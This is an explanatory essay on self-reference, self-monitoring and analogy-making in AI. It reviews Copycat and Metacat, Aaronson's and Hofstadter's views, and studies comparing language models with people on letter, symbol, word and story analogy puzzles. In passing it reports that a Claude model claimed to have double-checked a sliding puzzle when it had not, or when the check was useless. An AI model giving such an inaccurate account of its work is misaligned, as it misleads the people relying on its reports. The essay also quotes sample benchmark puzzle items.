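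Copycat looks for such answers by running many small routines called codelets. Each one examines a few letters and may propose a link, such as that *b* follows *a*. Concepts in a network, such as "successor" and "opposite", become more or less active depending on what the codelets find, and the active concepts influence what later codelets look for. A single number, the temperature, is high when the program's current reading of the puzzle is disorganised, and the codelets then choose almost at random. As a coherent reading forms, the temperature falls and their choices become more predictable.

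On *xyz*, Copycat usually tries to take the successor of *z*, fails, and tries again. According to Marshall, it sometimes does this thirty or forty times before it happens to try something else. Copycat can find patterns in the letters but not in its own behaviour, because it keeps no record of what it has done. For the same reason, it can't explain why one answer is better than another. In *Beyond Copycat*, Marshall and Hofstadter (1996) set out to fix this weakness.

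Marshall built their fix into a program, Metacat, which keeps a log of the important events in a run, such as a new rule, a failure or an answer. One run on the *xyz* puzzle used 1,558 codelets but logged only twelve events. Metacat logs each failure with the ideas that were most active at the time. Other codelets then search the log for patterns, much as Copycat's codelets search the letters. If they find several failures that involved similar ideas, they can suppress those ideas, which pushes the program towards another reading. On *xyz*, for instance, Metacat may suppress the idea that letters in the same position correspond, which can lead it to the answer *wyz*.

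It doesn't always work. Marshall describes a run in which *eqe* changed to *qeq* and Metacat had to change *abbbc* in the same way. The program formed two rules. One was to swap the letters, and the other was simply to make them *q*, *e* and *q*. It preferred the first because it was more abstract, but there is no obvious way to swap three different letters. Metacat kept trying for about 3,000 steps before a codelet detected the repetition. It then suppressed some of the ideas involved, failed again, and finally stopped with the message "this is getting boring, I can't think of anything else to try". (The boredom is for show. Marshall, in *Metacat Home Page*, explains that a setting replaces the chatty commentary with more neutral wording.)

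Metacat improved on Copycat by stopping, since Copycat would have kept repeating itself. But when Metacat stopped, it already had its second rule, which would have given the answer *qeeeq*. Claude's first attempt at Sotala's sliding puzzle went wrong in a similar way, since Claude had learned a suitable algorithm but didn't use it.

Metacat also stores its answers along with the ideas that produced them. A new answer can lead it to retrieve an old one, and it can write a comparison of two answers in English. Marshall and Hofstadter wanted a program that could "make analogies between analogies". Metacat combines analogy and self-reference in a more practical way than Gödel's proof does, because it examines its own history, recorded in the log, with the methods it already uses on letters.

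Copycat and Metacat are modest evidence that intelligence needs self-monitoring. They show that a program can be good at analogy and still get stuck because it has no record of its own steps. But Marshall and Hofstadter wanted Metacat to explain its answers, not to make better analogies, and the group later said it was only at the very beginning of getting programs to observe their own behaviour. Having a record also isn't enough, since o1 kept losing at noughts and crosses to the same strategy even though all of its lost games were in its context.

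### Aaronson's reply

Aaronson's post criticizes both the lesson that readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), in which the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer could match a human mind. Aaronson points out that Penrose disagreed with Hofstadter about whether AI was possible but agreed that the answer depended on self-reference.

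Penrose argued, roughly, that a mathematician can see that Gödel's formula is true, while the formal system it belongs to cannot prove it. The same is true of any comparable system, so he concluded that no such system, and therefore no computer, can do everything the mathematician does. He suggested that the brain uses physics that a computer cannot imitate.

The usual objection is that the mathematician knows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent (never proves a contradiction), and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To know that the formula is true without that condition, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. Nobody could be confident of this for a system complicated enough to reproduce a human mind. Aaronson thinks Penrose was wrong and says most experts agree.

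Aaronson argues against Hofstadter's readers from the history of logic. Self-reference was central to the birth of modern logic and computer science, but its most famous uses were to prove that certain things cannot exist: a list that pairs off the whole numbers with all the real numbers, a proof system for arithmetic that is both sound and complete, and a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone who only wanted to write down the axioms of set theory or build a computer would not need to think about self-reference. The computer's builder would just have to make sure that the machine was universal, meaning that it could run any program it was given.

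Self-reference then arises as a by-product. Set theory can prove theorems about itself, and computers can run programs that take their own code as input, although nobody added a special part for either purpose. Aaronson sees language models' talk about themselves the same way.

The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, supports the point about computers. If a program can take the text of any program and do something with it, such as count its lines, then there is also a program that does the same thing to its own text without being given that text. This is true in every general-purpose programming language.

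The simplest example is a program that prints itself, which programmers call a quine after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. This text is a template for the whole program. It contains the beginning of the first line, then `%r`, which marks a gap, then `\n`, which stands for a line break, and then the second line. (Inside a template, Python needs `%%` to produce a single percent sign.)

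The second line fills the gap in the template with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The output is therefore `s =`, the quoted template, and then `print(s % s)` on a new line, which is exactly the program above. The program uses the template twice, first as a pattern to fill in and then as the text that fills it. Gödel's formula uses *k* in the same two ways. The program relies on an ordinary way of inserting one piece of text into another, since Python has no special feature for this kind of self-reference.

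Aaronson credits AI's success to a different set of old ideas, which connect intelligence with prediction and prediction with compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program ("write 01 half a million times"). A million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the full list of results. Nobody can calculate the shortest length in general, and Aaronson notes that the proof of this is self-referential, but one can keep finding shorter programs. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because the predictable parts take up little space. To predict text better, a model has to learn the regularities that make it predictable, including the ways people talk about themselves.

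### How far the reply reaches

The history of AI supports Aaronson on what engineers had to build. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), Mitchell said that Copycat worked well with letters but that its creators didn't know how to extend it to subjects people care about. Models trained to predict text did extend to such subjects. This doesn't refute the Hofstadter group's theory of people, since the group was trying to understand human minds, not to make computers smarter. But it is strong evidence against the idea that engineers would have to start from that theory.

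The argument from universality is weaker. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a self-examining program exists, but not that any particular program is one, or that training will find one. Copycat, for example, ran on a universal computer that could equally well have run Metacat, but it still tried to find the successor of *z* thirty or forty times. It had no self-monitoring until Marshall wrote that capability into Metacat.

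Universality may also not fully apply to language models. A single forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry out a calculation of arbitrary length. A model gets closer to a universal computer when it writes out its work and rereads it, which is the same feedback that Aaronson declined to count as self-reference.

Some kinds of self-reference achieve little. The quine reproduces its own text perfectly but cannot check whether that text is any good. If the programmer mistyped a word in the template, the program would print the faulty version without signaling an error. Talking fluently about oneself could also happen without any such check, so the fluency that Aaronson cites is weak evidence of self-monitoring.

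A system can also contain self-reference that nobody built into it. *Principia Mathematica* is the best example, since Whitehead and Russell tried to keep self-reference out and the system allowed it anyway. This supports Aaronson, because the self-reference arose without any effort to add it, and also Hofstadter, because it shows that a system's design is a poor guide to whether it contains a loop. Despite Aaronson's doubts, the idea of a strange loop would be useful if it correctly predicted where language models fail.

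By 2026 it was also less clear that nobody had built anything of the kind. Alexis Hunt, who raised introspection in a comment on Aaronson's post, pointed out there that developers use models to supervise the training of other models, which Hunt called a limited "external introspection". Hunt added that models can review their own work before they hand it in. Neither practice requires a model to have access to its own internal states, but reviewing its own work is a form of self-monitoring.

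Aaronson's reply has little bearing on Hofstadter's other thesis, about analogy. Compression even gives a reason to expect analogy, because a program that described rain shadows, snow shadows and gaps in a population separately would be longer than one that described the common pattern once and listed the differences. If good prediction favours shorter descriptions, training on text should push a model towards shared structure. But a model can also lower its prediction errors by memorising, so experiments are needed to find out how strong this push is.

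### Does rereading one's own output count?

Aaronson has good reason to refuse to count a model's rereading of its own tokens as self-reference. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours, and each pattern determines the next. The game also takes its own output as input, but most of its patterns are not about anything, including themselves.

Hofstadter defines a strange loop as feedback that crosses levels and leads to a system that represents itself. Copycat and Metacat illustrate the difference between this and simple feedback. Copycat's temperature is simple feedback, since it depends on what the program has done so far and affects what it does next. Marshall calls it a "very crude" form of self-watching because it reduces everything to a single number. Metacat logs a description of what it did and why it failed, and other parts of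 the program use that description to change course.

By this standard, whether a model's rereading counts as self-monitoring depends on what it has written. If a model continues a story about a lighthouse, each new word affects the next, but the text isn't about the model's own work. If it writes "the seventh move was illegal, so go back to the sixth" and does so, it is monitoring itself, because the text describes its work and changes what it does next. The mechanism is the same in both cases. Self-monitoring can still go wrong. When Claude wrote that it had double-checked the sliding puzzle, either it hadn't done so or the check was useless.

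Rereading also resembles Hofstadter's central cognitive loop, in which the mind looks at what it has just called up and is reminded of something else. That loop is part of the thesis about analogy and doesn't require a self. So the feedback Aaronson set aside may matter a good deal for thinking even if it isn't a strange loop.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter had been a severe critic of earlier language models, but in a 2023 podcast interview he said that some of his core beliefs had collapsed. Around 1960, computers had seemed so rigid to him that anything like a human mind looked hundreds of years away. He was completely surprised that language models are feed-forward, meaning that signals travel through the network in one direction only. He would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network, and he took this as a sign that he had been naive. He thought the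 human mind might be less mysterious than it had seemed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *I Am a Strange Loop*.

This concession matters because it comes from the person with the most reason to expect that thinking needs loops. But "feed-forward" describes a single pass, and a model makes many passes to write a long answer. The success of language models is therefore good evidence that deep thinking doesn't need loops inside the network on each pass, but not that it can do without loops altogether.

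In the same interview, Hofstadter said that systems like GPT-4 seemed to have something more that merited the word "I", and worried that this was already happening. Despite the concession about thinking, Hofstadter kept the theory of the self, and still maintained in June 2025 that the strange loop explains "quite clearly what 'I' and consciousness are" (Horgan, 2025, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*). Hofstadter was also still afraid, and compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and speeds up for fun. In an essay from about 1993, Hofstadter had asked whether our evolutionary successors in the year 2493 would count as "us". Hofstadter later changed the date to 2093, and was now thinking of 2033.

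### What a system would fail at

These theses can explain the blind spots of language models only if they imply particular failures. In the 2021 interview, Mitchell said that a self-driving car without analogy could not handle a situation slightly different from its training, and that a network might learn from millions of pictures to recognise a bridge over a river but would never extend that concept to "bridging the gender gap". Mitchell doubted that models like GPT-3 would learn this kind of abstraction, even with enough data. Current chatbots explain the phrase easily, but it is common enough that they could have learned it as an idiom.

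The other abilities have different consequences:

| If a system lacked | It should fail to | It could still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analogy | Apply a known pattern of relations to something that looks new | Do well on problems close to its training text |
| Self-monitoring | Abandon a failing method, catch its own slips, or judge how sure to be | Make good first attempts and find mistakes in other people's work |
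| Introspective access | Report a change in its internal state that left no trace in the text | Do almost any ordinary task, including checking its written answers |
| A strange loop, in Hofstadter's full sense | Have an "I" | Possibly do any of the above |

The last row is why the dispute over consciousness matters here. If a strange loop explains only what it is to be an "I", then no number of right or wrong answers would show whether a model had one. The hypothesis that self-reference explains the blind spots has to rest on self-monitoring, perhaps with help from introspective access.

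Analogy and self-monitoring are also hard to separate in practice. A program can give up after three identical errors without using analogy, but a language model seldom repeats a mistake word for word. To recognise that two failed attempts were the same attempt in different forms, it has to identify what they have in common, as Metacat did by comparing the ideas behind its failures. A model that keeps making the same kind of mistake might be monitoring itself but failing to recognise the similarity.

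Mitchell also suggested that people understand others by analogy with themselves, mapping their own mind onto someone else's. If so, a system with no model of itself would also be bad at predicting other people. That may not hold for language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of text about how people behave and could predict behavior without referring to themselves.

A lack of self-monitoring would explain why Claude did not catch its illegal moves in the sliding puzzle, but neither thesis specifically explains why it made them.

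## Experiments on analogies in letters, words and stories

Psychologists and computer scientists now test language models on the kind of letter puzzle that Copycat solved. These puzzles require almost no knowledge of the world, so a wrong answer is unlikely to result from ignorance. An experimenter can also change the alphabet so that a memorised answer no longer works.

### One puzzle in two alphabets

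In the ordinary alphabet, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to? Most people replace the last letter with the next one and answer *i j k m*.

A language model could give that answer without applying the rule. Letters in alphabetical order are very common in text, so the model has learned that *m* follows *l*. People have also been publishing puzzles like this one since the 1980s.

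Suppose the alphabet ran in the following order, printed here in groups of five to make letters easier to find: *xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e*.

In this alphabet, *n* comes straight after *t*, and *s* comes straight after *c*. If *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*, the rule is the same as before, to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, so *p d i c* changes to *p d i s*. A solver that fell back on the ordinary alphabet would answer *p d i d*, and one that copied the change literally would answer *p d i n*. In the ordinary alphabet, rule and habit both lead to *i j k m*, but here they lead to different answers, so the answer is evidence of which one the solver used.

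The reordered puzzle also takes more work, because the solver has to find each letter in an unfamiliar list. A solver could understand the analogy but lose its place in the list. Much of the debate about these experiments is over whether such slips explain the models' mistakes.

### GPT-3 against students

The argument began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six rules: extend the sequence, replace the last letter with its successor, replace the first with its predecessor, remove a repeated letter, correct a wrong letter, and sort the letters. Many puzzles added complications, such as doubling every letter or reversing the order. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, *i i j j k k l l* should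 change to *i i j j k k m m*.

GPT-3 scored above the students' average, mainly because it did better on puzzles without complications. The kinds of puzzle that students found hard were mostly hard for GPT-3 too. It also did well when the second half of a puzzle switched from letters to words, as in "if *a b c* changes to *a b d*, what does *cold cool warm* change to?" (*Cold cool hot* applies the same rule to temperatures.)

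Webb and colleagues also invented the digit matrix test, a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last one missing. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on it, and could not have memorised the answers because the test was new. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text, without anyone training the model on such problems. They noted as a sign of fragility that GPT-3's scores on the letter puzzles fell when they wrote each puzzle as a complete sentence, though the scores stayed within the students' range.

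### The drop on reordered alphabets

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing its training data. When they reordered the alphabet and used larger steps between letters, GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every rule.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) followed with a more systematic test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets out of non-letter symbols. They gave each of 263 people 14 puzzles, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Melanie Mitchell had earlier built Copycat with Hofstadter.

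On puzzles without complications, people averaged 75% correct across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. More importantly, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabet became less familiar, most of all with symbols.

People were less robust when the problems had one added complication. Their overall score dropped to 36%, against 27% for GPT-4, and they did especially badly when the alphabet was made of symbols. People and models both did poorly on harder analogies even in the ordinary alphabet, so the experiment supports a claim only about simple ones.

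Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by giving them the reordered list and asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time, so simple confusion about the alphabet is unlikely to explain its mistakes on the puzzles.

The digit matrices gave a more mixed result. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from the last square to a random one, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Neither score changed much when they replaced the digits with symbols, so unfamiliar symbols alone were evidently not the problem. Moving the gap may have hurt GPT-4 because a model trained to continue text can fill in a missing piece more easily when it comes at the end.

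### Was the problem counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a solver must count to convert the letters of a reordered alphabet into positions, and language models were known to count badly. A model might therefore fail these problems even if it is good at analogy.

To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one puzzle, which used the reordered alphabet above, it had to work out what *k w b f* changes to if *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*. Without being told to use code or think about positions, GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up where each letter fell in the alphabet. Counting from zero, it found *v* at 15 and *m* at 17, so the last letter had moved two places. It then moved *f* from 6 to 8, which is *t*, and answered *k w b t*.

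With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles where the relevant letters were adjacent in the alphabet, and 30 of 60 where they were two steps apart. Without code, it did significantly worse. A second reordered alphabet, made for the study, gave nearly identical results, which is evidence against memorisation.

Almost half of GPT-4's errors (23 of 50) also followed a rule that fitted the example but was less abstract than the intended one. In one problem, *x k l y w* changes to *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. For *h r q a j*, sorting gives *j r q a h* and swapping gives *h a q r j*. The swapped answer counts as wrong, but it is still an analogy. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors were of this sort.

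Lewis and Mitchell disagreed. They argued that a solver only needs to know what "next" means in the list provided, and doesn't have to work out that *b* is the sixth letter and *p* the twenty-first. Mitchell and Hofstadter had deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter puzzles because they wanted to study analogy in general, not tricks with numbers. Lewis and Mitchell also pointed out that code helped less with sorting and repairing sequences, where positions are less useful, and that Webb and colleagues had not tested code on symbol alphabets.

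They are right that the puzzles don't require counting, and their own check showed that GPT-4 could find the next letter. But their models had to answer without writing out any steps. To solve a puzzle, a model must find the change, look up the letters, and apply the change to the new string. It might manage each step separately but not all of them at once.

The comparison in the reply has a related weakness, because Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could reason at length first. The improvement may have come from writing out the steps rather than from counting specifically. Under either explanation, the model's errors came from carrying out the solution, and it remains open whether the model had identified the analogy.

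One set of failures fits neither side's account very well. When GPT-4 had to continue a sequence with the letter two steps along, it got nine out of ten puzzles wrong. In those nine, it assumed that the letters in the example were adjacent instead of using code to measure the gap. In the tenth, it measured the gap and answered correctly. GPT-4 had a reliable method and usually failed to use it, as Claude did with Sotala's sliding puzzle. This looks more like poor self-monitoring than an inability to count or to make analogies.

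### Reordered alphabets in late 2026

The models in that exchange are now several generations old. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) tested five recent models on the reordered puzzles. Each model configuration received 1,200 puzzles. For each of the six rules, 100 puzzles used adjacent letters and 100 used letters two steps apart.

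| Model | Adjacent letters | Letters two steps apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People scored 51.5% on the harder set in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues. Four of the five models beat that, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes. A solver that kept reverting to the ordinary alphabet could not score 97% on these puzzles. The sharp drop that Lewis and Mitchell found was therefore a weakness of the models they tested and the way they tested them, not a permanent limit of language models.

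The study has limits, most of which Long and colleagues state. They used one alphabet and six rules, which they never combined. They ran GPT-5.4 at a high setting for reasoning effort and the other models at their default settings, so the models did not have equal computing budgets. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% on adjacent letters, slightly below Kimi-K3. The human score came from a different experiment, so it allows only a rough comparison with the models.

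Memorisation is again a concern, because Hodel and West had used the same alphabet in 2023 and Webb and colleagues had since put their puzzles online. Any of the five models may have trained on them. The lowest scores in the table suggest that exposure alone would not produce a high score. Still, a new alphabet takes seconds to make, and a high score on one would be stronger evidence of analogy-making.

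Some of the low scores may also exaggerate the models' weakness. When the letters were two steps apart, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the sequence-repair puzzles and GLM-5.3 only 7%. Long and colleagues accepted only answers that exactly matched the expected one. When Webb and colleagues examined GPT-4's errors on the same kind of puzzle, all ten followed a valid alternative rule. Qwen and GLM may also have made a different analogy from the intended one, but checking this would require reading their wrong answers.

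Long and colleagues did not test any model from Anthropic or Google, or OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models, but their results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that language models can't make analogies, at least analogies as simple as these. GLM-5.3's results better fit the hypothesis that the ability is present but unreliable, since it solved most of the puzzles with adjacent letters but its score halved when the same rules used a wider gap.

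### Children and unfamiliar symbols

Adults have had many years of practice with puzzles and lists, so children make an interesting comparison. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Everyone solved the same five types of puzzle in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet, and then in an invented alphabet of symbols:

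`* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`

In one puzzle, `* @` changes to `* %`, and the task is to work out what `~ $` changes to. In this list, `%` comes after `@` and `{` comes after `$`, so the answer is `~ {`.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
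| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did no worse with symbols than with letters. GPT-4o did much better than the children with the Latin alphabet, but much worse than they did with symbols.

To find the cause, Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models directly for the next or previous item in each list. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, so its lower scores on the puzzles did not come from failing to find the neighbouring symbol. Llama had trouble with the symbol list even on these direct questions. All the models could apply a rule that only repeated a symbol, which requires no knowledge of the order, but they had more trouble with rules that required the previous item or the one two places after. Stevenson and colleagues concluded that the models' concept of an alphabet as an ordered list of any items did not carry over to an unfamiliar list.

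The models and the children made different kinds of mistakes. The models copied the change literally in 5% to 21% of their answers, depending on the model, and the children never did. But the children's wrong answers were usually further from the expected answer than the models' were. For example, three children wrote just *m m* when asked to change *m m n n*, where the expected answer was *l l n n*.

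This is the best evidence here for a difference between human and machine analogy, but Stevenson and colleagues limited each of the models' answers to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. A child can look back and forth along the list before answering, and the nearest equivalent for a model is to write down a few steps. A fairer comparison would allow that, and GPT-5.4's high scores on reordered letters suggest that it could matter a great deal. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, but its newest models date from 2024, so it can't show whether current models still fall behind children on symbols.

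### From the meaning of words to symbols

Letter puzzles are inherently limited because letters don't mean anything. Hofstadter's examples of analogy mostly depend on picking out the relevant feature of a rich situation, such as the blocked flow that a rain shadow shares with a snow shadow. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues designed puzzles that require some of this in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They tested 194 Brown University students, most of them undergraduates, and several models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B did best among the models.

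One puzzle pairs animals with symbols and asks for the symbols that go with a human. A horse is `****`, an ant is `!!!!!!`, a chicken is `!!` and a dog is `****`. The number of symbols is the number of legs, and the type of symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal, so the answer is `**`. Solving the puzzle requires ignoring nearly everything about the animals except these two features. In this group of puzzles, the best model did at least as well as people in every condition, and better when two features mattered at once.

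In another group, the relation between words was the clue. If a square is `C C C`, a rectangle is `c c c` and a circle is `C C`, then an oval should be `c c`, because an oval is a stretched circle as a rectangle is a stretched square. None of the three models did significantly worse than people. But it is possible to guess the answer from the symbols alone, so Musker and colleagues also wrote puzzles in which the words were essential:

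| Word | Symbols |
| --- | --- |
| pants | `H # H` |
| glove | `X # X` |
| torso | `V` |
| foot | `Z` |
| head | `M` |
| shirt | `V # V` |
| hat | ? |

A shirt covers a torso, and its symbols are the torso's letter written twice with `#` in between. A hat covers a head, so the answer is `M # M`. Someone who looked only at the symbols would guess it about one time in four. People and Claude 3 got roughly 70% of these puzzles right, but GPT-4 and Llama got only about 35%. The three models had scored about the same on the easier version, so GPT-4 and Llama probably solved some of those puzzles by matching symbols.

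Changes that should not matter also affected people and models differently. When Musker and colleagues shuffled the order of the rows, people did as well as before and all three models did worse. When they replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", people mostly ignored the words and completed the pattern of symbols, but the number of correct answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3 fell by around half or more. GPT-4 had solved about 90% of the same patterns without any words, so it could do the task but failed to filter out the irrelevant words.

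One irrelevant row, such as "pillow", lowered the scores of both students and models by about 25 percentage points, although the kiwi problem in Mitchell's essay made irrelevant information look like a special weakness of language models. Students also lost much of their accuracy when the words formed a sensible pattern until the last one, but they still did better than all three models.

Musker and colleagues concluded that language models can reach human performance on such analogies, though probably not in the way people do. They tested no model newer than Llama-405B, which Meta released in 2024, so the effects of row order and misleading words may be smaller in newer models.

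### Pairs of words

The most familiar analogies have the form "*king* is to *queen* as *man* is to what?" Language models have always been good at these. An old theory treats each word as a point in space and finds the answer by starting at the third word and repeating the step from the first to the second. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the positions of the three words, the answer should lie near *C* + (*B* − *A*), the fourth corner of a parallelogram.

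In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave 846 such problems to six models, including GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared their answers with earlier human answers. They also asked 390 people to rate a selection of the completed analogies from 1 to 7. Answers from five of the six models got higher average ratings than the human answers. For "*enigma* is to *puzzlement* as *explosion* is to what?", the models' answer, *shock*, got 6.38, while the best human answer, *chaos*, got 5.62.

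The models' advantage was small, at most 0.18 of a point on average. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, because the human average was low mainly due to a long tail of poor answers. At their best, people were as good as the models, but the models were more consistent.

However, word pairs are weak evidence about analogy in general, because text contains so many related pairs and many completions need only an association between two words. A longer analogy requires the solver to keep track of more relations.

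### Stories with the same causes

Two stories are analogous if the same kind of event causes the same kind of result, even when the characters and setting are different. In 1993, the psychologist Dedre Gentner and colleagues published a set of 18 story analogies that researchers still use. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) gives this example.

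A teacher wants a pay rise. The principal raises his own pay but says there is no money for the teachers. The furious teacher sets fire to the principal's office.

Which of these stories is more like it? In the first, a sailor wants leave. The captain announces a holiday for himself but not the crew, and the angry sailor blows up the captain's cabin. In the second, a sailor wants leave, becomes impatient and tries to blow up the captain's cabin. The captain then goes on holiday and makes the crew stay behind to repair the ship.

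The two sailor stories have nearly the same characters and events, but only the first is about revenge for unfair treatment, so it is the right answer. A solver that compared the stories by their vocabulary would have little basis for choosing between them.

GPT-3 was clearly worse than students at these problems, and Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better. But Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4's answers depended on the order of the choices. In their test, it chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right story came first and in 13 of 18 when that story came second, while people scored 78% either way. The order is irrelevant to the analogy, so the difference shows a bias that an average score would have hidden.

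Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often matched the original story sentence by sentence. In one problem, a mule thinks some pears look rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them. In the right story, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to find out, but can't afford them. The wrong story lacks this parallel. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the right stories to remove such parallels, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Surface likeness seems to have helped both, and with only 18 stories, the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

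Inani and colleagues found support for this suspicion. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then picked the choice whose numbers were closer to the original's. This crude measure of similarity was right 78% of the time, compared with 85% for people. A score in the high seventies on these problems is therefore little evidence that a model is reasoning by analogy.

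Newer models did somewhat better. With the order of the choices balanced, GPT-4o scored 82% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 85%, and both scores rose to around 90% when the models first wrote hints about the stories. They wrote these hints without outside help, so the improvement came from an ability they already had. But the problems that were hard for the models were mostly not the ones that were hard for people, which suggests that the models solved them differently. Inani and colleagues caution that scores close to the maximum make such comparisons less reliable.

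McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, made the task harder and tested newer models. They used several hundred short narratives, each illustrating a proverb. In one, someone remembers the struggle to start a business and has no regrets. In another, a young presenter called Lily becomes stronger with every obstacle. Both fit the idea that hardship improves people, but they have little else in common. A model saw one story and scored 20 others by how well they matched it. Some of the stories that didn't match were deliberately similar to it on the surface.

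GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked a matching story above a non-matching one 89% of the time. Two small Llama models did so less than 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Surface similarity therefore doesn't mislead every language model. McGovern and colleagues had found in early trials that the usual choice between two stories was too easy to be informative, so the 18 older problems are probably no longer useful for testing strong models. But people often sum up stories with proverbs, and a model may have learned which kinds of plot go with which proverb.

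Language models may still struggle with more distant analogies. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested whether people and a range of language models could carry a pattern over from real objects and physical phenomena to changes in an abstract grid. People solved these puzzles reliably, and the models did much worse. But a model may also misread the grid's layout, so its failure could have nothing to do with analogy.

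### Finding an analogy that nobody has pointed out

All these experiments give the solver both halves of the analogy. Outside a laboratory, someone with a problem usually has to find the other half. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, call this step retrieval and distinguish it from mapping, which matches the parts of two situations once both are known. Hofstadter was retrieving when rearranging the letters of a surname reminded him of the Danish pier, since nothing in the puzzle mentioned a pier.

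Retrieval is difficult because the useful case could be anywhere in a person's memory and may look nothing like the present problem. People prefer analogies based on shared relations when they see them, but they tend to recall cases that look similar on the surface. A model that failed at retrieval would therefore be failing at something people also find difficult.

Webb and colleagues ran a small test of it on GPT-3, using a problem that one of them, Keith Holyoak, had studied with Mary Gick decades earlier. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of this unaided, but more do if they have first read about a general who can't send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress,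 so he sends small groups down many roads at once.

GPT-3 behaved in much the same way:

- With the tumour problem alone, it suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour.
- With the general's story first, it found the solution with several rays, and could explain that the army corresponded to the rays and the dictator in the fortress to the tumour.
- With two irrelevant stories added, it went back to the injection.
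- When told to consider the earlier stories, it picked out the general's and found the solution again.

The fourth case shows that GPT-3 could make the analogy in the third, but it didn't do so without a hint. By the test set out earlier, the ability is unreliable rather than missing. Irrelevant stories had the same effect on people in the original research. Webb and colleagues described their test as preliminary, and it covered only a handful of problems.

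In another of these problems, GPT-3 was given a story about a genie who moved jewels between bottles, then had to explain how to move gumballs between two bowls with simple tools. It matched the parts of the two stories correctly but proposed absurd contraptions. It failed because it understood too little about physical objects to use the analogy, not because of difficulty with retrieval or mapping.

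GPT-3 also returned to its first answer once the general's story was no longer in its context. A model can draw on far more cases from its training text than any person can from memory, but it can't draw on its earlier conversations unless a harness supplies them.

In *Have humans lost their analogical edge?* (February 2025), Holyoak wrote that language models could solve analogies that people set for them, but that the spark of spontaneously noticing a useful comparison "has yet to be struck by an AI". That judgement now looks too strong. AI systems have since begun to settle famous open problems in mathematics, and it is hard to see how they could do so without finding some useful ideas that nobody had pointed out to them.

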